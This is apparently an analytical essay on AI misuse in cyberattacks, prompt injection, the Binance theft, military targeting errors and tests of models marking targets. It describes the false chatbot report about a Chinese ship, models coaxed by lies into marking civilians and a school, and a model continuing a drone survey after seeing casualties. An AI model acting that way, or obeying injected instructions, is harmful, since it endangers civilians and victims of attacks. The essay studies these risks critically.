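*GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026), published on 16 November 2026, describes the best-documented case of an agent working alone. Google's analysts believe it was the first cyberattack that AI ran from end to end, according to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026). Investigators had the attackers' code and a server holding victims' data, so the finding does not depend on a model provider's description of its logs. The data suggested that the victims were French websites in media, entertainment and education. Comments in the code were in Russian, but Google named no group or state.

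"End to end" describes only the intrusion. People still built the system, and its configuration file included instructions for a human user. "First" is also debatable, because *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, had by the next day listed 25 attacks since 2023 that AI reportedly ran on its own.

That database holds 289 reported attacks in which someone has stated or credibly suspected the use of AI, and it lists AI use as confirmed in 146 of them. AI carried out part of the attack itself, rather than only assisting a person, in none of the 27 attacks from 2024, 13 of the 80 from 2025 (16 percent) and 79 of the 177 from 2026 up to mid-November (45 percent). Part of the rise may come from investigators looking harder for signs of AI. Only 57 of the 289 cases have reports from two or more independent publishers.

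Anthropic's later report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), supports the same conclusion. It covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, according to CyberScoop. Reuters quotes Anthropic as finding that AI carried out or orchestrated the work in most of the operations, often with people overseeing it. However, Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and new, and it cautions that they "aren't typical misuse" (quoted by the radio station WDBO), so the finding is weak evidence about ordinary crime.

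Attackers also no longer need to be especially skilled. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a beginner who left obvious gaps in the work but whose agents breached 14 companies. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* relays a case from Google in which a criminal took under six hours to plan, build and run a campaign that captured thousands of credentials.

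### What is left when the attacker makes the connection

Advice not to connect models to computer systems affects only the people who follow it. The beginner who breached 14 companies connected the agents, and the companies had no say. A victim might not even use AI. Once an attacker has connected a model, three things can still prevent the harm: the model may refuse, the provider may notice the attack, or the victim's defences may hold.

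Refusals are weak on their own against someone who keeps trying. Suppose a model refuses 99 out of 100 versions of a harmful request, and each attempt is independent of the others. An attacker who tries 300 versions will probably get at least one through:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

Monitoring improves the odds considerably. Suppose that each attempt has a 1 percent chance of working and a 2 percent chance of getting the account banned, and otherwise changes nothing. The chance that the attacker succeeds before a ban is then:

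0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.02) ≈ 0.33

An attacker who can open two more accounts after being banned gets three such chances, which raises the probability of success back to about 70 percent. Real attempts are not independent, and a single success rarely completes an attack. But the value of a refusal still depends on how quickly the provider notices the attempts and how hard it is for a banned attacker to return.

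Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Monitoring does catch people, but nobody knows how many it missed. The company found that the most dangerous users now stood out for their ability to orchestrate the model's work rather than for their technical skill.

Refusals and monitoring do little to stop attackers who run a model on their own machines, so protection depends mainly on the victim's defences. The system that Google found combined leading commercial models with ones the attackers hosted themselves. No provider can monitor a self-hosted model, and attackers can remove its safeguards through further training. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists this removal of safeguards as a weakness.

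Kapoor and Narayanan's case for resilience is strongest here, because fixing a server's known weaknesses makes it harder for either a person or an agent to break into.

The speed of attacks makes defence difficult. Otto reports that Google counted 22 flaws in August 2026 that attackers had exploited before the software's makers knew of them, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. Google does not attribute all of these to AI. After the makers of PHP, a programming language behind many websites, repaired two flaws in October, hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days. Most didn't work, and Google thinks AI probably wrote them. Google's analysts also found that automated tools leave conspicuous traces that an alert defender can find.

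Defenders can use the best models to find weaknesses in their own systems in the months before downloadable models catch up, but they have this head start only if providers keep attackers from using the best models freely. Refusals and monitoring therefore still matter, even though a determined attacker can eventually use a downloadable model instead.

### Text that takes over an agent

In prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email, a web page or a file. The harness adds that material to the same prompt as the owner's request, and the model cannot reliably tell whose instructions to follow. Natanzi and Tang distinguish this from jailbreaking, which is getting a model to break its safety rules. A hijacked agent may not break any of those rules. Sending a file is normal for an office assistant, and the harm comes from sending it to the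 wrong person.

The access an owner gives an agent limits the damage a hijacker can do, unless the agent or the hijacker finds a way to widen that access. *사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까* (Lee, 2026), a column by a South Korean lawyer, discusses an agent that summarises documents. Such an agent does not need to read every customer record or send data to arbitrary addresses. A thief who wants it to leak the customer list needs it to have both powers, so removing either one prevents the theft even if the model obeys every planted instruction.

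Lee also explains that checking identities doesn't solve the problem, because a hijacked agent logs in with the valid account the company gave it. Someone has to check whether the company allowed this particular task, which is much harder than checking a password.

Least privilege works well for the summariser because its job is narrow. An agent that answers customers' emails has to read messages from strangers, look up records and send replies, and it can't do its job without all three. Its owner can limit whose records it opens for a given message. Within that limit, the number of successful hijacks depends on how often the model follows a stranger's instructions, and the stranger can keep rewriting them.

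### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's biggest cryptocurrency exchange. The investigation firm TRM considers it the largest cryptocurrency theft on record and found that most of the money moved in about 20 minutes (Associated Press, *Blockchain intelligence firms link North Korea to $6.3B hack on Binance*, 2026). The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean state-sponsored group, but North Korea denies any role.

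Binance's account of the theft, published on 3 November, begins in June. Greig (2026), in *Binance CEO says 'months-long campaign' led to $6.3 billion theft*, reports that an engineer who wanted to install a popular AI coding tool downloaded malicious software instead. Binance replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned about the engineer's colleagues. In September they used a fake job interview to compromise another engineer's computer. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, writes that on 20 October they used that computer "together with an internal AI tool" to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they began moving money with stolen credentials.

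Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the victim's AI tool was the only new element of the attack. Segal says the rest was conventional, including an overly broad permission, and "none of it required a model". Segal calls the hack the first large incident in which the public record even raises the question of what hackers can do with a company's own AI tools.

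Even if the other steps didn't require a model, as Segal claims, the attackers may still have used one. Binance can examine its own machines, but it may not be able to tell from them whether the attackers used a model to write their software or the fake recruiter's messages. Changpeng Zhao, who founded Binance, told the Oxford Union that AI is aiding attackers across the industry, according to Ingham (2026), in *Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day*, but that is a general impression and not evidence about this theft.

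The tool's role is also unclear. Binance refers to "compromised internal AI tooling", and the published accounts do not mention prompt injection. The attackers already controlled an engineer's computer, so they may simply have used the tool as that engineer could. A model would then have had even less reason to refuse than one reading a suspicious email, because the request would have come from a real employee's account.

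Without the AI tool, the attackers would still have had the engineer's computer and the ability to replace legitimate programs on it with malicious ones. They had already spent months on the operation and might well have reached the two developers some other way, perhaps more slowly or with a greater chance of discovery. The theft is therefore poor evidence that they needed the tool, though it is good evidence that thieves will use an AI tool's access when they find it. Without knowing what they asked the tool to do, we can't judge whether a more careful model would have stopped them.

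Revoking access faster might have saved far more money than a better model would have. Greig reports that the first transactions took almost $400 million, about 6 percent of the total. They set off an alert and Binance began investigating, but another $1.4 billion in bitcoin then left, followed by dozens more transactions. Binance says it lost time because it had to work out how to revoke access during the theft. Even a procedure prepared in advance would have had to work within minutes.

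### How far such attacks reach

The Binance theft is more than six times California's $1 billion threshold. Excluding the $2.85 billion that Binance and others froze, the loss is still about $3.5 billion. Binance has promised to cover its customers' losses, which would shift the loss to Binance without reducing it.

The theft probably still falls outside the statute's definition of catastrophic risk, because people appear to have directed it throughout. The AI tool also doesn't explain the size of the loss. In February 2025 the exchange Bybit lost $1.5 billion in a theft that the FBI also blamed on TraderTraitor. In both cases, a single successful attack could reach a great deal of money.

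In the attack on French websites, by contrast, nobody supervised the intrusion, which is the conduct that California's law describes, but Google reported no damage near that scale. To combine an unsupervised intrusion with that much damage, an attacker would have to run an unattended agent against a system where one breach can cost billions or kill people.

Critical infrastructure is the most obvious place to look for such a system. Chemical manufacturers and government agencies were among the targets in 2025, and Otto mentions activity against an American aerospace organisation in 2026. The 2025 campaign was espionage. To cause an explosion at a chemical plant, an attacker would also have to reach the equipment, know how to make it fail dangerously, and do so before the staff could shut it down or take manual control. Agents' success at stealing documents is little evidence of how well they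 would manage those later steps.

Researchers disagree about how much AI will change terrorism. Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, treats a major cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible concern. It examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute, which is a sensible focus because their choices can still affect the outcome when the attacker ignores all advice. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that the effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses.

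*Will generative AI fundamentally change terrorist threats*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, is also sceptical. It finds that many feared threats remain hypothetical, and that terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt. That history is less reassuring about coding agents, which are already cheap, accessible and easy to adapt, and the beginner with 14 victims apparently found one reliable enough.

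A record of past attacks can also lead analysts to underestimate future risks. Anyone who took the Bybit theft as the upper limit for thefts of its kind would have been wrong by a factor of four within 20 months. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) calls the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience the Lucretius problem, and proposes that analysts systematically write and refine scenarios for disasters that have not happened.

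## The Minab school strike and the false report on a Chinese ship

An attacker who wants to cause a disaster with an agent has to gain access to a system that can do enough damage. Armed forces already control such systems, so a language model with no connection to a weapon can contribute to a disaster if officers act on what it writes.

This nearly happened during the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because a chatbot had given a false answer about its cargo. On the first day of the same war, a missile killed more than a hundred people at a school in the Iranian city of Minab. The American military was using an AI targeting system that day, but nobody has shown that a language model chose the school.

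### A wrong answer in a standard format

Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the ship incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. That spring, an analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific had asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the cargo manifest of the ship, which was in the Middle East. According to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), which quotes CNN at length, the chatbot "fused together" public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications). It wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program.

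The analyst missed the error and used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. Schuler (2026) writes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like conventional intelligence. An officer who had received the chat itself would at least have known that the claim came from a chatbot.

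American forces planned to intercept the ship. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, learned that the analyst had used AI, and found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called off the operation, and the ship continued its voyage.

CNN's four unnamed sources did not all confirm every detail. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces the passage attributing each claim. All four sources described the plans to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board it. One of those two and a third source said military planes were already in the air. Only one source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

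No official response confirms or denies the story. Schuler writes that the Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN, while Raw Story writes that they declined to comment. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that US Central Command, whose area includes the Middle East, also gave no immediate answer. Two weeks later, Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026) still described the story as "as-yet independently unverified".

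CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. TechSpot's *An AI hallucination nearly started a war between the US and China* says it is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or the government's own. Nobody outside the military can therefore ask other models the same question, as Anthropic did after its incidents. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* describes the finding as made up, but most of the published details are also consistent with the model having misread a real item on the manifest.

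"Almost started a war" is one person's judgement. According to The Maritime Executive, a boarding would almost certainly have caused a significant diplomatic incident with China. War would have followed only if China had responded with force or the boarding had turned violent, and both governments had then let the fighting spread. A boarding party might also have discovered the mistake by looking at the cargo.

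### A school recorded as a naval facility

A Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab on 28 February. Air Force Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, reports that at least 168 people died, more than 100 of them under 12. *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation, gives an estimate of 120 children. The counts may not conflict, since the first includes adults. Both are more than twice California's threshold of 50, although the state's definition would exclude a lawful military strike.

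The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. It had once been inside the installation's perimeter, but satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show that a wall went up between the two sometime from 2013 to 2016. The school had its own website and was active on social media.

The Los Angeles Times found that an intelligence analyst noticed the changes at the site in 2019 and flagged them in a digital tool. The tool wasn't linked to the official database that the American military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old.

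The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. In 2020, the US Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies.

More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether AI had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a person had verified it. They were still waiting for an official explanation when Air Force Times reported on the strike.

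### What Maven did, and what Claude may have done

The AI system in use was the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme whose first director, General Jack Shanahan, turned to Google for the software. Google withdrew after thousands of its employees signed a petition, and Shanahan then gave the work to Palantir (The Nation, 2026). The early software picked out possible targets for armed drones. The current system combines satellite images, drone video, radar and signals intelligence on one screen, classifies targets, recommends weapons and prepares strike plans.

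Air Force Times writes that Maven used Anthropic's Claude to rank targets by strategic importance and draft legal justifications for strikes. The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026) reports that the military was still using Claude when the war began, hours after President Trump said the government would stop using Anthropic's tools.

Accounts of Claude's contribution differ slightly. The Decoder writes that Claude "suggested roughly 1,000 targets on day one". Air Force Times, citing the Washington Post, writes that the software generated hundreds of coordinates, which helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets. A system can produce coordinates for a target that people chose long before, or rank a list that people compiled. Neither account shows that Claude proposed the school, ranked it or wrote anything about it.

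Outsiders have had little way to learn more. A month into the war, Bateman and Manson (2026) noted in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* that key details of how the military used AI in Iran remained largely hidden.

The best-supported explanation for the strike does not depend on AI, although TechSpot writes that AI targeting based on outdated information may have contributed. CNN's sources, who had been briefed on preliminary findings, said Central Command created the coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Any system that accepted the old database entry without checking it would have treated the school as a naval facility, however well it ranked targets. Former military officials told Semafor that "humans — not AI — are to blame". Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company and has no inside knowledge of the strike, thinks the missile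 simply went to the coordinates it was given.

Air Force Times also cites Pentagon figures, first published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent. Those figures are a good reason to check what Maven identifies in images, but they explain little about Minab, where the known error was in a written record.

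Fixing that error would have required giving the targeting system more access, whereas in the cases involving coding agents, narrower access would usually have reduced the harm. A link between the analyst's tool and the target database could have saved the school at Minab. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and send anything odd to a person. But combining sources isn't enough. In the ship case, the chatbot had both public and secret information and still got the cargo wrong.

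### Eighty-six seconds a target

A force that hits 1,000 targets in 24 hours hits one about every 86 seconds:

86,400 seconds ÷ 1,000 ≈ 86 seconds

The time to check each target would have been 86 seconds only if one person checked them all, one after another, and started when the war did. If 100 teams had divided the targets among them, each team could have spent nearly two and a half hours per target. The military can also do much of this work before a war begins, and Central Command did review targets before the operations against Iran.

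We also can't tell from the average how anyone used the time. Suppose a reviewer needed ten minutes to search the internet for signs of civilians at a target. Checking 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, which 21 people could do in one eight-hour shift. Such a search might well have found the school's website. The pace of the campaign did not make this check impossible, although it looks easier in hindsight and some schools have no website.

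It is less clear whether anyone had the job of doing it. American targeting doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign, but it is not publicly known whether Central Command used it. Shanahan said there was no excuse for failing to verify intelligence. He also described targeting as a neglected profession and said he could barely find people for it as early as 2017.

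Politico reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the workforce of the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence by about 90 percent and reduced Central Command's team for assessing civilian casualties from ten people to one. Air Force Times suggests that the people who should have verified the Minab data were already gone. That may be right, but the wrong entry had also gone uncorrected for years when those offices had more staff.

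Repeated review is a strong barrier only if the reviewers can make different mistakes. Suppose that each of three reviewers misses a wrong target one time in ten. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is:

1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/1,000

If all three reviewers check the same outdated record, they will probably all miss the error, and the second and third reviews add almost nothing. This would explain how several reviews of the building left the entry unchanged. More time would have helped the reviewers only if they had used it to check other sources.

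### Why people accept a machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had people do a simulated flight task with or without a computer aid that was usually right. People with the aid missed events that it failed to point out, and they followed its advice when it was wrong, even though other instruments that were always correct contradicted it. People without the aid did better on the monitoring part of the task.

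The analyst who passed along the chatbot's answer made the second kind of error. Staff at Central Command would have made the first kind if they had relied on Maven to warn them about schools, but nobody has shown that they did.

Experience with AI affects the bias. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task with a national security setting. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew the most. If a military hands AI tools to everyone at once, a short training course could therefore move people from too little trust to too much. But the participants were members of the public, and neither experiment tested a chatbot that can write a fluent argument for its answer.

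A system's confidence ratings can make the problem worse. In 2021, an experimental Air Force targeting program was right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions but rated its confidence at 90 percent. Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer, blamed the training data. An officer who used that rating to decide which targets to recheck would have missed many of the errors.

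People can also trust equipment too much when no AI is involved. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter jet. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that Navy investigators pointed to an "expectation and false belief" that two systems for recognising friendly aircraft were working. One of the systems had been down for about three hours that evening, and the crew had labelled two friendly jets "unknown".

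A military lawyer with the carrier group saw friendly markings on what the crew had taken for an enemy cruise missile, and then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times quotes the investigation's finding that the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. For a human check to work, the person who detects an error must reach someone who can stop the action, and that person must act before the weapon arrives.

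### Why officials caught only one of the errors

The claim that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons was new and startling, and a commander who heard it would have good reason to ask how anyone knew. The school's entry was old and was one of at least a thousand targets. It described a naval facility next to a naval base, which would not have surprised anybody.

Officials who doubted the ship report could also trace it to the one analyst who had written it, who could presumably tell them about the chatbot. Someone who doubted the Minab entry would have found old imagery that agreed with it. A note in a separate American intelligence tool and the school's public website both contradicted the entry, but a reviewer had to think of looking there.

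The kind of operation also mattered. Troops need time to reach a ship, and a commander can recall them until the last moment. Even after boarding, they could have looked at the cargo before anyone used more force. People who fire a cruise missile at a building can't look inside before it hits.

A person's background knowledge can sometimes make up for a lack of time. Rodriguez, introducing an interview with the military analyst Paul Scharre, recalls the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, whose computer system reported in 1983 that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Petrov judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five. The officials who saved the ship may also have had background knowledge that made them doubt the report, but CNN's sources do not explain what made them look again.

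The answer would help show whether the check works in general or happened to work once. Officers will probably catch many such errors if a rule requires them to trace the sources behind any report before they use force, but they may miss the next one if this catch depended on one person's hunch. CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before, and Schuler relays CNN's finding that the military has no single standard for verifying information from AI. Errors that nobody catches may also never come to light, particularly when the resulting strike looks lawful and doesn't hit a school.

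### Biddle's case against worrying about rogue AI

Biddle (2026), a reporter at The Intercept, argues in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* that the technology industry, politicians and journalists are fixated on the wrong danger, rogue AI. The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents encouraged that fear. In the ship case, the model worked "under direct human supervision" and did not escape from a sandbox, but Biddle thinks the result could still have been a war between nuclear powers that led to human extinction.

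In a Guardian article, the AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender similarly argue that policymakers pay too much attention to hypothetical superintelligence and too little to unreliable AI in dangerous settings. Three months before CNN's report, AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) warned that fear of AI launching nuclear weapons had led people to neglect more realistic threats.

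Biddle is right that containing the model would not have prevented this incident. The chatbot did what the analyst asked, with information it apparently had permission to use. The harm would have come from troops following orders. OpenAI could have protected Hugging Face by disconnecting its test machines, but the military can't cut its commanders off from intelligence reports.

"Direct human supervision" is too generous, though. Only the analyst is known to have seen the chatbot at work, and the analyst missed the error. The commanders who prepared to board the ship didn't know until late that a chatbot had supplied the reason for the operation. A label on the report would have given them a much better chance to supervise the model as well as the operation. Biddle's headline also overstates the neglect, since members of Congress had been asking about AI and human verification since March,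 though in connection with Minab rather than the ship.

The sharper disagreement is about what the case implies for the models. Biddle argues that no computer has ever had "bad intentions" and objects to reading the July incidents as evidence of them. Someone can accept that and still worry about how models behave. Making a false statement is model behavior, just as issuing a deletion command is, and a different model might have answered that the manifest did not show what the cargo was for. The Maritime Executive notes that recent frontier models are less likely to invent results, although they still make mistakes. If so, the choice of chatbot could have determined whether the planes took off.

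This reply is much weaker for Minab, because the false statement there came from a database that people maintained. Claude's behaviour would matter if Claude handled the school's record and another model would have questioned that record. Karen Gibson, a former director of intelligence at Central Command, said after the strike that a commander will ultimately be responsible, "not a machine or a software engineer". That settles who should answer for a strike, but the commander still needs to know how often the software is wrong.

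The question will matter more as more of the military uses these tools. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* quotes the strategy Hegseth released in January, which aims to give three million civilian and military personnel access to AI models at every classification level. TechSpot reports that analysts face growing pressure to use AI to produce reports faster.

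The military has reasons to hurry. Fortune (2024) describes an earlier project on Chinese fentanyl trafficking in which AI helped a contractor find far more than human analysts had found alone. Opponents use the same tools. Schuler reports that Anthropic stopped an Iran-linked user who had Claude help build a system for tracking American naval forces from public information.

Suppose that 30,000 of the three million ask one question a week whose answer could lead to the use of force, which makes 1.56 million answers a year. If 1 in 10,000 contains a serious falsehood and people miss 1 falsehood in 100, the number that get through in a year is:

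1,560,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/100 ≈ 1.6

These numbers are invented, but they show why a better model might help less than expected. If a new model makes a tenth as many serious errors, only about 0.16 should get through each year, or one every six years. But analysts who rarely see a wrong answer have little reason to keep checking. If they come to miss one error in ten, about 1.6 will get through each year, as before.

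## Tests of whether models will pick out targets

Nobody outside the American military knows whether Claude had anything to do with the choice of the school in Minab, but anyone can show a model pictures of the same place and see what it marks. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, ran this test and two others on 14 models from eight American and Chinese developers. It published the results on 17 November 2026 in *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons*. The tests measured the models' willingness to do the work when asked, not how well they did it.

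### Drones, a long survey and Minab

For the first test, the researchers, Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov, built a computer simulation of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine, with trenches, villages, soldiers, civilians, journalists, ambulances and medics. They placed almost 200 camera views in it to imitate attack and observation drones, then asked the models to mark military targets in the pictures.

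In the second test, a long survey, a model looked at pictures from an observation drone one after another and reported whether people were visible. When it reported people, a simulated strike followed and the model saw the result. In one version, the model also chose where the drone went next.

The third test used real satellite images of Minab from 2024 and 2025, which show the school beside the military complex. The models had to mark and rank targets.

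About half of the models identified targets as soon as the researchers asked, and nearly all the rest did so after the researchers lied about the purpose of the task (Terrill, 2026, *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds*). Developers can also run classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests regardless of how the model would respond, but no classifier blocked a request in the study.

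*You Can Trick Claude Into Drone Striking Civilians and Wounded Soldiers* (Wilkins, 2026) gives some of the rates for the drone pictures, and *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the rates for Minab.

| Model | What it marked | Plain request | After the lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Any target in a drone picture | 36% | 82% |
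| GPT-6 Astra | Any target in a drone picture | 6% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | The school in Minab | 69% | 72% |
| GPT-6 Astra | The school in Minab | 0% | 28% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | The school in Minab | 0% | 41% |
| GPT-6 Luna | The school in Minab | 0% | 34% |

Each rate for Minab comes from 32 trials, so Opus 5.5's results with and without the lie differed by one trial. A model that never marked the school in 32 trials could still have a true rate of up to about 9 percent. The zeros also don't show that OpenAI's models recognised a school. GPT-6 Astra rarely marked anything in the drone pictures until the researchers lied to it, so it may well have left the school unmarked because it was refusing the whole task.

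In the drone pictures, models often marked civilians, ambulances, and soldiers who were surrendering or too badly hurt to fight, all protected by the law of war. The word "often" comes from Vals AI's summary, which gives no rate.

Most models also continued the survey after seeing casualties. In one run, GPT-6 Astra worked through all 30 locations and was shown pictures of the aftermath following 20 of its reports. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote in its reasoning that one picture looked like a scene with casualties, then added "that's fine, just report".

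The survey is a useful test of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that a model can't tell what its output is for. The first request was to say whether a drone could see people, which a rescue team would also need to know, so a model had little reason to refuse. The pictures of the aftermath then supplied much of the missing context. A model that continued after receiving them had far better evidence about its role than one that writes a single phishing email.

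A model's willingness to mark targets can change quickly between versions. Antipov reports that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, marked at least one target in 6 percent of trials with satellite images, while Opus 5.5 did so in 92 percent. A customer who replaced the older model with the newer one would have had a far more compliant targeting aid without changing any permissions. These rates count every trial in which the model marked a target, right or wrong, so they don't show that the newer model is worse at telling a school from a barracks.

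### What the tests leave out

Most of the drone pictures were computer-generated. A model that recognised them as artificial had less reason to refuse and might behave differently with real footage. The satellite images don't have this problem. In the newsletter AI Realist, msukhareva had already described an informal experiment in which Claude picked out the same school as a primary target. That experiment is weak evidence on its own, but its result agrees with the larger test.

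Vals AI did not measure how accurate the models would be in a real weapon, whether their answers complied with the law of war, or how they would perform in American military work. General-purpose models are also currently too slow, and need too much computing power, to guide a drone in flight. The researchers worry that people could instead have such models label large amounts of battlefield footage, where speed matters much less, and then train a specialised targeting system on the labelled footage.

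Other researchers have tried to measure how well models follow the law when choosing targets. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, proposes a benchmark that counts how often models acting as agents in a simulated conflict choose civilian targets, or targets with both civilian and military uses. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that evaluators should test whether these systems are fit for their purpose under the conditions in which armed forces actually use them. Tests that use a drawn battlefield or a war game do not meet that standard.

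A company that sells evaluations benefits from alarming results, but the developers don't seem to have disputed these. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic told TechCrunch that the examples broke its rules and that it was developing more safeguards, and OpenAI said it was working on changes to its models' training that cover drones.

The researchers also never asked a model to decide on a strike, which models typically refuse to do. That refusal may protect less than it seems to, because a harness can pass a marked target to a person or to other software without asking the model whether to strike. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who studies autonomous weapons, told Scientific American that a system which generates target lists for human approval has already "automated, essentially, the targeting element". Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, calls the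 distinction between decision support and autonomous weapons superficial in practice, because automation bias weakens the human check, and concludes that a model too unreliable for one is too unreliable for the other. That conclusion fits a reviewer who approves whatever appears on the screen, but it goes too far when the human check is good, as it was when officials stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship.

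### What the models are able to do

A willing model that can't do the work poses little danger. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (September 2026) examined models' ability, rather than their willingness, to find people and write software for weapons.

For the first, models had to work out which social media accounts belonged to the same person, where someone had taken a photograph, and where the author of a week's posts lived. The accounts were invented, but the photographs and posts were real. Claude Mythos Preview took about 11 minutes to assess a typical set of accounts that an analyst would need two and a half hours just to read. Its median error in locating photographs was 37 kilometres. In an earlier study that used different pictures, the median error was 151 kilometres for the best players of GeoGuessr, an online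 game in which players work out where a scene is.

When models tried to locate the homes of the people who had written the posts, the best model had a median error of about 20 kilometres. At least one of the six models placed 135 of the 1,697 people within a kilometre of home, though Anthropic thinks 23 of those were mostly lucky guesses. These estimates are far too inaccurate for aiming a weapon at a house, but they would help someone decide where to look next.

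For the second kind of work, models wrote and improved flight software for simulated drones. Claude Opus 5 did best in the main test, where its drones hit their targets in 20 percent of 540 launches. No model could reliably handle the hardest conditions. Anthropic regards these results as a minimum because a real developer would also have the internet, help from other people and physical tests. But the results could also overstate the models' ability, because a simulation leaves out many of the difficulties of real flight. The comparison between models and the trend over time are more reliable. In Drone-Bench, a separate set of drone tasks that Andon Labs gave to 15 models, Anthropic reports that newer models got successively further on every task.

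Anthropic concludes that current models can help people identify and locate others and design software for parts of weapons. It did not directly measure how much a model adds to what a group could do without one, and it expects shortages of materials and manufacturing equipment to continue to limit many groups. Models that anyone can download performed worse than the best models, but well enough to concern the company. Its staff had also found users who were using Claude for this kind of work.

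The company responded with classifiers that block requests related to weapons development, but two months later no classifier stopped Vals AI. These findings are compatible because a filter designed to recognise weapons engineering may well not flag a request to mark objects in a picture. But the gap shows how much protection depends on the developer having anticipated a particular use.

### The rifle and the hobbyist

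One person can connect a model to a weapon. In January 2025 OpenAI cut off access for a hobbyist who had linked its voice interface to a motorised rifle mount. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Shuts Down Developer Who Made AI-Powered Gun Turret* describes a video in which the developer speaks commands and the rifle quickly aims and fires at nearby walls.

A person told the rifle when to fire and roughly where, and the model translated that speech into instructions for the machine, so on this evidence the rifle was not an autonomous weapon. Still, one person had connected a commercial language model to a gun, and the model had evidently complied.

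OpenAI's rules forbid customers to use its services to develop or use weapons. The company told Futurism that it had found the violation itself and had told the developer to stop before reporters asked. It enforced the rule only after the rifle had fired, and it could ban the developer effectively because the model ran on its own computers.

### What a refusal is worth

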